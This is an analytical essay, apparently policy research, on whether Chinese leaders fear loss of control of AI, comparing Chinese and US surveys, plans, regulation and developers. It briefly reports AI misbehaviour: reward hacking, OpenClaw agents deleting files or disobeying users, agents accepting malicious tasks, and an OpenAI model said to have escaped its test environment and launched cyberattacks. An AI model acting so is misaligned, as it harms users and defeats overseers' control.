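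The Party could also silence these scientists easily. University presidents are generally Party officials, as Singer and colleagues note, and a private word from one of them would leave no public trace. But proponents argue that the Party seldom lets senior figures keep repeating a line it rejects, so its tolerance of Yao must be significant. Both Yao and Zheng gave their warnings at the government's flagship conference, and Zheng spoke in its main forum, which several ministries backed.

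This reply is right that the subject is acceptable. An ambitious researcher in China can work on loss of control without fearing for his career, which matters for the field's future. But the Party can permit a view without sharing it, as it did with Zeng's support for the pause. The reply would be stronger if the leaders had given something up to follow the scientists' advice.

Scholars have changed Chinese AI rules before, as when regulators softened the 2023 draft rules for generative AI. But those scholars were asking for looser rules, which the government also wanted for economic growth. It is much harder to find a binding rule that scientists worried about loss of control have won against developers' interests.

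Xi's language on AI safety grew stronger in 2026, and one leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". But in DigiChina's forum on the speech, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributed the change to China's progress in AI. She argued that Beijing could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as remote while Chinese models lagged, and takes them more seriously now that its own models are approaching the frontier. The scientists may still have helped by having an explanation of the dangers ready when the leaders began to look for one.

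### Advisers with a short reach

The record best fits the view that the scientists are advisers, but only on general ideas. Xue, Zheng and Yao have had real access to the leadership, and they or people close to them probably helped get officials to discuss loss of control. The Party-state has so far only tolerated the scientists' calls for measures that would bind Chinese developers, such as red lines and proof of safety before release. They act as its messengers mainly through CnAISDA, where the message is largely that China wants to take part.

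A warning from Yao is therefore good evidence that China's leaders have come across the idea of losing control of AI, but weak evidence that they fear it. Such a warning might be about 1.2 times as likely if they share the scientists' fear as if they don't, which makes it no stronger evidence than a premier's general remark about safe AI. A similar warning from Xue might be slightly stronger evidence, because he has worked with officials for longer and tends to stay closer to what they are willing to say.

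## Check whether Western observers hear a representative set of Chinese voices

Foreign readers know about Yao, Xue and Zheng because somebody invited them to speak, the authorities let them travel or publish, and somebody else translated and quoted them. If worried experts get through these steps more easily than their colleagues, Western readers will overestimate how common worry is in China. This is selection bias, which arises when the people or texts observed differ systematically from the whole group.

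### From a Chinese opinion to a Western reader

IDAIS exists to reduce extreme risks from AI, so its organizers have good reason to invite people who take those risks seriously rather than engineers who dismiss them. Broader expert panels include few people from China. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts. Of the 211 who gave their region, 167 were from North America or Europe and 17 were from all of Asia.

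Journalists who write in English tend to interview people who speak it. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) quotes interviews with three people: Jeff Ding, who teaches in Washington; Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI; and Fu Jie, then a visiting scholar in Hong Kong. It also takes much of its evidence from a Concordia report. But language can also keep Western audiences from hearing people who are worried about AI. Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo are among the Chinese scientists most vocal about safety, yet *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that Western media have covered them less than some others.

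The state also influences who goes abroad. In 2025 the authorities told AI executives to avoid the United States and its allies unless a trip was absolutely necessary, and to report afterwards whom they had met, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in The Standard's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to that year's Paris AI summit. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that by May 2026 some top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval for any foreign trip. Academics and managers of state companies have faced passport holds for years, according to Nusca (2026), *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, so only the extension to private firms is new. Since 15 September the government has also been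 able to bar people from leaving if it thinks they endanger "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). These rules are meant to stop technology from leaking, but they also make it harder for foreigners to meet the engineers who build China's best models, whatever those engineers think about AI risk.

Translators then choose which texts to translate. The 23rd issue of Concordia AI's newsletter highlighted an expert at a national security think tank who warned that humans could lose control of AI. A safety newsletter should report that warning, but it has no reason to cover researchers who never mention the subject.

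Selective quotation further narrows what Western readers hear. An essay on national security that Concordia AI summarized in 2025 listed growing safety risks from AI, but also complained that advanced nations "maliciously block latecomers from catching up". A proponent can quote only the safety risks, and a sceptic only the complaint. A reader's impression of an author also depends on which of their works the reader sees. China Media Project found that two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer also contributed to the Chinese standard that puts "core socialist values" first. Someone who knew only the paper might well agree with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

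Finally, censors decide what people can publish in China. On 22 September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration began a two-month campaign against pessimistic content online. The examples in Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025) concern families, relations between men and women, and bad bosses, but Index on Censorship lists content that "spreads panic" among the targets, which could easily include predictions of an AI catastrophe. Yet the same regulator had released a framework covering loss of control that month, and state media have since published alarming material. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) is an interview in which Zeng Yi says safety should be the top priority. Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, translates a September Global Times report relaying warnings from three Anthropic researchers that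 AI could destroy humanity within the decade. So people in China can publish fears of AI catastrophe, though an article accusing the Party's own AI programme of recklessness would probably be harder to publish.

Where a warning is given also matters. Colville, in *_China_Chatbot_26*, calls the 2025 World AI Conference "a masterclass in signaling about AI to an international audience". Yao's remark about being "eliminated", Zheng's slide on self-improving AI and Xi's first known use of "loss of control" about AI all come from three successive years of this conference.

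### What the filters can do to a sample

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 Chinese AI experts are seriously worried about extreme risks, and that half of the worried experts attend a joint dialogue with foreigners, while only 5% of the others do. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The foreigners will meet 50 worried experts and 45 others. About 53% of the Chinese experts they meet will be worried, compared with 10% of all Chinese AI experts.

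If worried experts are only three times as likely to attend as other experts, 15 of them attend with the same 45 others, and their share of attendees falls to 25%. That still makes worry look two and a half times as common as it is.

Several weak filters can have a large combined effect because their effects multiply. Three steps that each favour worried experts by a factor of two together favour them by a factor of eight, which brings the share to 47%. A filter that works against worried experts, such as a ban on gloomy articles, lowers the share. Nobody has measured the actual factor for IDAIS or any other dialogue, so a foreign participant can't correct for it, but can stop treating the level of worry in the room as an estimate of how worried the profession is.

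None of this makes Andrew Yao's fear less sincere. Selection bias affects claims about how many experts share it.

### What surveys find

Surveys reach people who never attend a dialogue, though they too leave some people out. Three useful ones are *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

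| Survey | Respondents and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun | 1,032 people in China, 63 of them experts with academic honours; May–July 2021 | "Do you think Strong AI poses existential risks to human?" | 68% of all respondents said yes, and 72% of the honoured experts |
| Corvino and Li | 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University; April 2024 | How worried they were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race" | 17% agreed that it could, 64% disagreed |
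| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors of papers at leading AI venues worldwide; autumn 2023 | The probability that AI causes human extinction or something about as bad | Median of 10% among those educated in Asia, 5% among those from North America and Europe |

Zeng and Sun's survey looks the most alarming, but its question was loose. "Strong AI" meant AI that at least equals people at everything, and a respondent who saw a 1% chance of it killing everyone could honestly have answered yes. Many respondents expected such systems only after 2050, and 77% wanted them developed anyway. The sample also has a familiar weakness, because Zeng is one of the most frequent signatories of joint warnings and his team spread the questionnaire partly through its own WeChat contacts. But the survey came before ChatGPT and IDAIS, so respondents weren't repeating a line from those meetings, and "uncontrollability"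 was the worry they raised most often in their own words. That is probably the best survey evidence for claim 1.

Corvino and Li recruited students through message boards open only to the two universities and paid them up to 20 yuan, which should have attracted people with no special interest in AI risk. The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans in a near-identical poll also put AI last, so this ranking isn't peculiar to China. The students and Americans differed more clearly on other questions. In a YouGov poll with similar wording, 44% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause extinction. YouGov also found that about 60% of Americans favoured a six-month pause in developing large AI systems, compared with only 35% of the students, 43% of whom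 opposed one. But students are not experts, and these had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, which may have encouraged safe answers.

The results surprised one reader when they appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Survey*. Posts and articles about safety institutes had given him the impression that Chinese academics were generally more concerned than American ones, and he wondered whether he had relied too heavily on anecdotes. He may have, but a survey of students can't establish what academics think.

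The figures from Grace and colleagues suggest that researchers educated in Asia are at least as worried as Western ones. The Asian-educated group also expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. But this group includes people educated in India, Japan and South Korea, as well as graduates of Chinese universities who now work in California, so the survey doesn't isolate researchers in China.

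The surveys therefore leave a wide range for the share of Chinese experts who are worried. If 17% were worried and the factor of ten applied, about two-thirds of those at a joint dialogue would be worried. If 72% were worried, 96% of those at the dialogue would be. A visitor who finds that most of the experts he meets are worried has learned very little about whether 17% or 72% is closer to the truth.

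In polls of the general public, more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, against less than 45% of Americans, according to the Stanford figures in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. People can hold this view and still fear losing control of AI, as Zeng and Sun's respondents show. *China's Last Bus* also argues that outsiders can easily mistake fear for optimism in a country that remembers the huge job losses of the 1990s. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a comparison of Germany and China, every Chinese respondent gave criminal misuse of AI the highest possible risk score, 100, while AI surpassing human intelligence scored 40. The unanimity suggests that only a handful of people rated each statement, so the result is at most weak evidence that misuse is the more common fear.

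Counts of safety papers don't depend on who gets invited, and Concordia's counts show a steep rise. But they don't measure how much of a researcher's effort goes into safety. Fu Jie told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety research, partly because he couldn't get enough funding for it.

### The debate in Chinese

People in China regularly argue about AI online, often about jobs. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* describes how users of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, reacted to a court ruling on AI and layoffs. Many thought the case was really about a company trying to avoid severance pay, and doubted that the ruling would protect anyone.

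There is less sign of a popular debate about AI escaping control. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, one of them a professor at a Chinese university. The professor had raised the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever more capable AI, on the social network Weibo, and reported that "people don't think it's possible" or think it is years away. The professor also described Chinese AI companies as focused on applications and on making money. One person's account of Weibo is thin evidence, and the interviewers call their international comparisons speculative. They heard similar scepticism from Germany and Britain, and from academics in general, so doubt about an intelligence explosion may be the normal view outside Silicon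 Valley rather than specific to China.

### Chinese sceptics of extreme risk

The best-known Chinese opponents of restraint are Yin Hejun, the science and technology minister, and Zhu Songchun, the head of a state-backed AI programme. Foreign readers know their position from a summary in *The Economist* rather than from their own words. Others have narrower doubts. Gao Wen, the laboratory director, and a state-affiliated think tank see the danger as distant, while Dong and the foreign ministry are suspicious of how foreigners use talk of safety.

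This short list of sceptics tells us little about how many people agree with them. Scientists who find extreme risk implausible have no joint statement to sign or annual dialogue to attend, and they will rarely write essays about a danger they don't believe in. They could be a large majority of Chinese AI researchers and still be almost unknown abroad.

### Worry that stays out of sight

Filters can also hide concern. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan explains how an outcry over robotaxis in Wuhan led officials to take the threat of job losses seriously. He learned this mainly from influential people in China's policy circles. When he searched online for a "strike" that had reportedly paralysed the robotaxi system, he found nothing. The strike may have been only a rumour, or censors may have removed every trace of it.

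Officials could also be privately worried about loss of control, particularly if they thought admitting it would make China look weak or reveal a problem with a Chinese model. Proponents can fairly raise this possibility with anyone who treats official silence as proof of indifference. But they can't count the silence as evidence of fear, because officials who don't care about the subject would be just as quiet.

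People who distrust Beijing also choose their texts selectively. The same issue of Colville's newsletter corrected a story that *People's Daily* had rebuked the American chipmaker Nvidia. Colville says the newspaper had not done so. A sceptic who collects only hostile articles will have a sample as unrepresentative as a list of "promising signals".

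## Separate sincere fear from its rank among Chinese priorities

Claim 3 is about whether Beijing would give something up to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Even if Xi Jinping worries about that risk as much as Andrew Yao does, his worry helps a foreign negotiator only if it would lead Beijing to do so. Speeches are poor evidence of that because Beijing can make them without giving up much. Targets, penalties and companies' decisions about what to release are better evidence.

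### Why a sincere fear can change little

A government deciding whether to hold back its AI companies has to consider how much restraint would reduce the danger, as well as how bad the danger is. Suppose China's leaders see a 2% chance that someone will lose control of a very powerful AI system in the next ten years, and think that delaying China's best models by a year would cut this risk by only a tenth because American companies would carry on (these numbers are invented). The delay would then lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points, while the setback to China's AI companies would be certain and immediate. Leaders who were truly frightened could still refuse. They might accept the same delay if the Americans made it too, so a refusal to act alone is weak evidence about whether they would accept joint restraint.

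Distant dangers also tend to get lower priority than near ones, and unemployment and slow growth are problems this year. The state-affiliated think tank that Concordia AI wrote about gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority for this reason.

Officials may also lack the means to act on their fear. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both China and the United States, the bodies with authority over advanced AI lack the specialized capacity to evaluate it. If nobody in a ministry can judge a test result, a worried minister can do little with it.

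### What the five-year plan rewards

China's legislature passed the five-year plan for 2026–2030 on 12 March 2026. Five-year plans shape budgets, regulation and officials' incentives, so they are a good guide to what the Party-state will pursue. The table draws on EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

| Aim | Place in the plan | Target or instruction |
|---|---|---|
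| Growth | Economic development is the "central task" | Annual GDP targets; core digital industries to reach 12.5% of GDP by 2030, from 10.5% in 2024 |
| Technological self-reliance | A part of its own, with four chapters | Research spending to grow by more than 7% a year |
| Employment | A chapter of its own | Urban unemployment below 5.5% |
| Political and information control | Political security at "the top of the agenda" for national security | Further campaigns to clean up the internet |
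| Military strength | A part of its own, with two chapters | Faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" |
| AI safety | Some sentences in a section on regulation | Risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, with no number |

Eight of the plan's 20 headline indicators are binding, including those for grain capacity and carbon emissions. None of the eight concerns AI safety. That alone doesn't prove much, because GDP growth isn't binding either, but AI safety is also missing from the 12 non-binding indicators.

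*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, examines all 30 mentions of AI in the plan. It finds far more on safety than in the previous plan, and traces the wording on early warning and emergency response to remarks Xi made in April 2025. But the only dangers the planners named were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. They also called for "exploring pathways" towards general AI, the technology that worries the scientists most.

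The passage on AI risk contains nothing like the enforcement measures in the chapter on public safety. Under that chapter, local Party and government leaders are jointly accountable for workplace accidents, each industry is to have a list of priority inspections, and the central government sends inspectors. Planners include such measures when they want officials to fear the consequences of neglecting a danger.

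Pressure on officials is strongest in the AI Plus programme, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy. Its main text, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), sets a target for more than 70% of the relevant users to adopt AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Press reports sometimes inflate this. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) described the target as integrating AI into 90% of China's economy. Security is the last of the State Council document's 14 numbered items. It covers opaque models, invented answers and biased algorithms, and calls for the same monitoring and emergency systems as Xi did.

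The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates AI Plus, and other offices have set quotas for it. A manufacturing plan from eight ministries and agencies, translated by CSET, calls for 1,000 industrial agents, 100 datasets and 500 model applications. Singer and Sheehan report that Liaoning province promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Officials can count agents and yuan and report the totals to their superiors, but the State Council's document sets no target for the number of safety tests.

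Spending is harder to compare. The State Council gave no budget for either AI safety or AI development. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI and other technologies. The head of the planning agency cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030. No official has given a comparable figure for preventing loss of control.

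The plan focuses more on jobs than on any other AI risk. The planners want officials to monitor AI's effect on the labour market, retrain workers and help people keep their jobs. According to Sheehan, the Party also worries about public anxiety. These worries could slow the use of robotaxis or office agents, but they give no reason to stop a laboratory from training a more capable model.

### Which rules have force

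Chinese regulators most actively enforce the AI rules that govern what systems tell the public. Singer and Sheehan report that the filings companies must make before launching a generative AI service rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, and that special teams audit these services with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions. Companies must also register their recommendation algorithms and, since September 2025, label synthetic content.

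Under Article 21 of the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, regulators can warn a provider, order it to fix a problem by a deadline, and suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious. The cybersecurity and data laws add their own penalties. But none of the duties these penalties enforce requires testing for loss of control before release, so a developer could in principle release a model that passes every political question without checking whether it resists being shut down.

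The tests that do cover loss of control are voluntary. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology now includes it in its benchmark, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation to register. Concordia AI reports that the academy publishes results without naming the companies, so a poor score does not hurt a developer's public reputation. In 2025 the published results covered only invented answers and the security of coding models. Early results for 2026 covered agents on phones and other devices, which seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This may be because companies work hardest on what regulators check, though refusing a dangerous task may also be the harder technical problem.

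Zhao's *China's new AI rules* describes the 2026 measures on ethics, agents and human-like AI as a move from broad principles to detailed, operational rules. The ethics measures, which the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued on 2 April, come closest to a check before release. According to Concordia AI, they require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects. A cautious engineer can raise an objection with such a committee. But the developer sets up the committee, which could do its job by focusing on privacy or bias without considering loss of control.

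In September Concordia AI reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI, shortly before the third edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework appeared. Official attention is growing, but it has not yet produced a compulsory test, and in March Concordia saw no sign that a comprehensive AI law was imminent.

### What developers do

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the most on severe risks. It released tests of Chinese and foreign models alongside its July 2025 framework. AI Frontiers called this a significant step and noted that the laboratory had used the British safety institute's testing software. But the laboratory is state-backed and under less pressure to sell products than the companies.

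The companies have done less. DeepSeek did not renew its voluntary commitments in 2025, and Zhipu was among the Chinese companies that had not fulfilled their Seoul pledges. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names five companies that had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, all of them American and facing legal deadlines in the United States or Europe. Chinese companies might well write better frameworks too if Beijing set them a deadline. SemiAnalysis found that Chinese companies' model reports rarely come with safety results.

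Companies took more practical steps in autumn 2026. Concordia's newsletters reported that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that Moonshot was curbing the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks, and that ByteDance had a new safety department. They also discussed how DeepSeek deals with reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task. DeepSeek's work is the most relevant to loss of control, because a model that games its tests is pursuing something its makers didn't intend. Customers also won't want such a model, so DeepSeek would have a reason to fix the problem even if nobody there feared a catastrophe.

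Concordia's own tests of advanced models support the same conclusion. In May 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its measures of risk had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

The companies also continue to publish their models' weights, as DeepSeek did with R1 in early 2025 and Alibaba and Moonshot have done with Qwen and Kimi. China Daily, relaying an international report, said such releases had reduced the lead of the best closed models to less than a year in some cases. Beijing encourages these releases despite the dangers acknowledged in its regulator's 2025 framework. In August 2025 the State Council asked officials to create incentives for open-source work and encouraged universities to give students course credit for it. In March 2026 Premier Li Qiang praised Chinese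 models for leading the world's open-source community.

Open models also serve AI Plus directly. As Singer and Sheehan point out, the provinces can't each afford to train an advanced model, but they can adapt a free one. Keeping weights private would therefore slow a programme under which officials have quotas to meet. Two legal scholars at Tongji University have proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open models, especially highly capable ones. They don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they think a jump in capabilities could quickly change that. New export controls on AI followed in October 2026, though Concordia said they were not the end of open weights.

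An official who fears losing control of future AI systems could still reasonably share the scholars' view that today's models are safe enough to publish. The continued releases are therefore weak evidence about how much officials fear that loss of control, but much better evidence that the fear doesn't yet outweigh their wish to spread Chinese AI.

### The OpenClaw craze

In spring 2026 Chinese officials had to deal with a technology that worried them and that the public loved. OpenClaw is a free program for building AI agents that run commands on a person's computer. Its Austrian developer, Peter Steinberger, released it in November 2025 under another name. Chinese users called training an agent "raising a lobster", after the logo. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) describes users queuing for help installing the program on their laptops.

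The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine* reports about 85,000 active copies of OpenClaw in China in mid-March, compared with 48,900 in the United States. One Beijing programmer's installation business grew to more than 100 employees within weeks. City governments offered OpenClaw ventures cash and free computing time. Some users, who called themselves "lobster victims", reported that agents had deleted their documents or disobeyed orders.

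The first official warning came on 5 February, before the craze peaked, when the industry ministry's vulnerability database described some versions as relatively high-risk. More followed in March:

- On 11 March the same database issued "six dos and six don'ts", such as giving an agent as few permissions as possible (Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026)).
- That week the central government warned state companies and agencies against installing OpenClaw on office computers, and the central bank gave a separate warning about AI in finance, as Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* relates.
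- On 12 March the national computer emergency centre warned that weak default settings could let attackers take full control of a system (Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on OpenClaw*).
- On 17 March the Ministry of State Security published a manual for safe lobster farming, which covered malicious plugins, data theft and the takeover of devices (MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026)).

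The manual drew more than a million views on one social network, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the emergency centre's advice over 100,000 times. Nearly all the advice was about hackers and leaked data, though the emergency centre also mentioned agents that misread what their users want, a mild form of the control problem.

National guidelines followed on 8 May. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes them as highly significant, because officials had until then treated agents as another use of language models. The guidelines call for tiered regulation, risk monitoring, testing and certification, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026). In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development*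 (2026), an official listed "behavioral loss-of-control" among the risks of agents. The Chinese phrase contains *shikong*, the word Xi used about AI two months later. In the Q&A, the phrase appears alongside privacy leaks and unauthorized actions, so it probably refers to agents that do things their users didn't ask for.

The same official repeated the 70% adoption target and called the guidelines a concrete step in carrying out AI Plus. The guidelines' opening lines, in Sinocism's translation, give the same purpose, as does Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines also describe 19 settings for using agents. Twelve days later, Alibaba launched MuleRun, a commercial "always-on AI workforce".

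Officials acted quickly and protected the state's own computers first. They left private users free to install OpenClaw, and the goal of the guidelines was wider use. Steinberger, who now works at OpenAI, told Bloomberg that people in many Chinese companies might lose their jobs for *not* using it. The case shows that the Party-state handles moderate risks from a technology it wants by publishing warnings, writing standards and continuing to promote adoption. It is a poor test of how Beijing would treat a catastrophic danger, because a deleted document is a small harm and a ban would have been an overreaction.

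### Control and growth in turn

Singer and Sheehan's history of Chinese AI policy gives the best reason to expect that safety will rise in rank. They describe a cycle with four eras:

1. From 2017 to early 2020, Beijing felt behind and promoted AI with heavy investment and few rules.
2. From 2020 to late 2022, it felt strong. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, and Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and wrote the first rules on algorithms and deepfakes.
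3. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Beijing felt behind again, and growth had fallen to about 3%. This was when regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI, which had demanded "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, an effectively impossible standard.
4. Since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Beijing has felt confident about its technology but not about its economy.

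On this account, China's leaders are freer to tighten control when they think Chinese companies are doing well. The new measures of 2026 and Xi's stronger language fit this pattern. Better Chinese models also make the danger more immediate for China, so the leaders' fear and their freedom to act on it could grow together. If that continues, a compulsory test for loss of control would be a natural next step.

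But the cycle is a weak basis for that forecast. It has turned only three times, and Singer and Sheehan say that China's technological confidence and its economy now push policy in opposite directions, which makes Beijing harder to predict. "Control" in the earlier tightening also meant control over information and companies. For example, the 2022 algorithm rules required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy". Another tightening could bring more censorship without any rules on AI systems that resist shutdown.

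### Does development always win?

Sceptics can argue that Chinese safety policy has never seriously obstructed AI development. Regulators softened the 2023 rules, and the government delayed a comprehensive AI law in the same period. The 2026 guidelines on AI agents help to spread their use. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the generative AI rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a phrase common in Party circles. On this view, Beijing treats safety as a way to make products reliable enough for everyone to use, and will drop any safety measure that hinders development.

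That describes AI policy since late 2022 well, but "always" goes too far. During the crackdown, the Party wrecked the for-profit tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars, and stopped the finance company Ant Group's stock market debut at the last minute. More recently, the authorities have restricted foreign travel and reportedly told headhunters to leave DeepSeek's staff alone. Such measures make it harder for a company to hire and to work with foreigners. Beijing accepts this harm to protect its secrets, as it accepted greater harm to bring technology companies into line.

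The Party-state can therefore make large sacrifices to address a danger it ranks highly, but so far it has not ranked loss of control that highly. This low ranking matters most for verified limits, because a government that has not made its own companies test for loss of control is unlikely to let foreigners check whether those companies have stopped building.

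## Apply the same tests to the United States

Beijing's low ranking of loss of control doesn't make China an unusually bad partner if Washington ranks the danger just as low. The same five questions apply to both governments: what the leader has said about losing control of AI, what the law requires, what the official testing body can do, what leading developers have promised, and what limits the government would accept abroad.

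The answers for the United States differ by institution. Only the administration can negotiate with Beijing, but much of the evidence of American concern comes from Congress, the states and AI companies.

### The administration

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Its definition of these models included models that could evade human control through deception. The order did not let officials block a model's release. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

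Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cites a report in *The Times* that the Americans had insisted that the summit's statement leave out existential risk. They still refused to sign it. China did sign, but Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the text as vague and without firm commitments, so signing committed Beijing to very little.

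The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. The plan backed research into how AI systems work and how to control them, largely because the armed forces need predictable systems. It also assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the official testing body, to check advanced models for national security risks.

Trump's remarks have varied. In April 2026 an interviewer asked him whether the government should have some safeguard on AI, such as a "kill switch", and he answered "There should be" (Reuters, *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks*, 2026). In July an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and carried out more than 17,000 cyberattacks. Trump said afterwards that "we're looking at controls" but that he didn't want to fall behind China, which he said had "virtually no controls" (Mitchell, *Trump Reveals If He’s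 Looking at AI Controls*, 2026). He was wrong about content, which China does regulate, but closer to the truth about loss of control.

*Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reported that by September Trump was blaming "negative forces" for predictions that he said would not come true. He also said that people would "always have something to stop them". *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that no AI kill switch exists, because a strong AI system runs on many computers at once. Trump accepts that someone may need to stop an AI system, but he seems to think it would be easy, which is almost the opposite of fearing loss of control.

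President Trump's main legal step was an executive order on 2 June 2026. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had been due to sign a stronger version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The signed order lets developers volunteer to give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order creates no licensing system, and that its focus on hacking continues a move from AI safety to AI security. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials had finished the testing framework but not published it.

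The administration went much further in one decision, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Beijing is not publicly known to have imposed a comparable restriction on a Chinese developer because of a catastrophic risk. The American concern was apparently hacking, so the case is evidence that Washington will make sacrifices to prevent misuse, but only weak evidence of what it would do about loss of control.

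### The official testing body

The Biden administration set up the testing body in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration removed "Safety" from its name in 2025, then renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

CAISI is weak for a country with so many leading AI companies. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, reports that the center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The center has also stopped publishing its research. It has one advantage over CnAISDA, which is that under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI it could get access to major new models before release.

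The June order gave the most important testing decisions to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence service. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. In October, Trump put his intelligence director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). That month the administration was also planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that political appointees will soften CAISSI's findings, though closer ties to the president could bring it more money.

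### Congress and the midterms

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger measures. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democratic congressman Ted Lieu helped propose after the OpenAI incident, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an out-of-control model, according to the German broadcaster DW. Six House members from both parties also wanted mandatory security audits by accredited auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

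In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause development of advanced AI (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, Reason magazine, November 2026). None of the official Chinese texts calls for anything so drastic. But the bill has not become law, and a single member of Congress can introduce a bill.

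The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for a law of this kind. Democrats won both houses and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), strong AI legislation is much more likely but would need Trump's signature. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both houses. The elections probably matter less for an agreement with China, because the president still directs negotiations.

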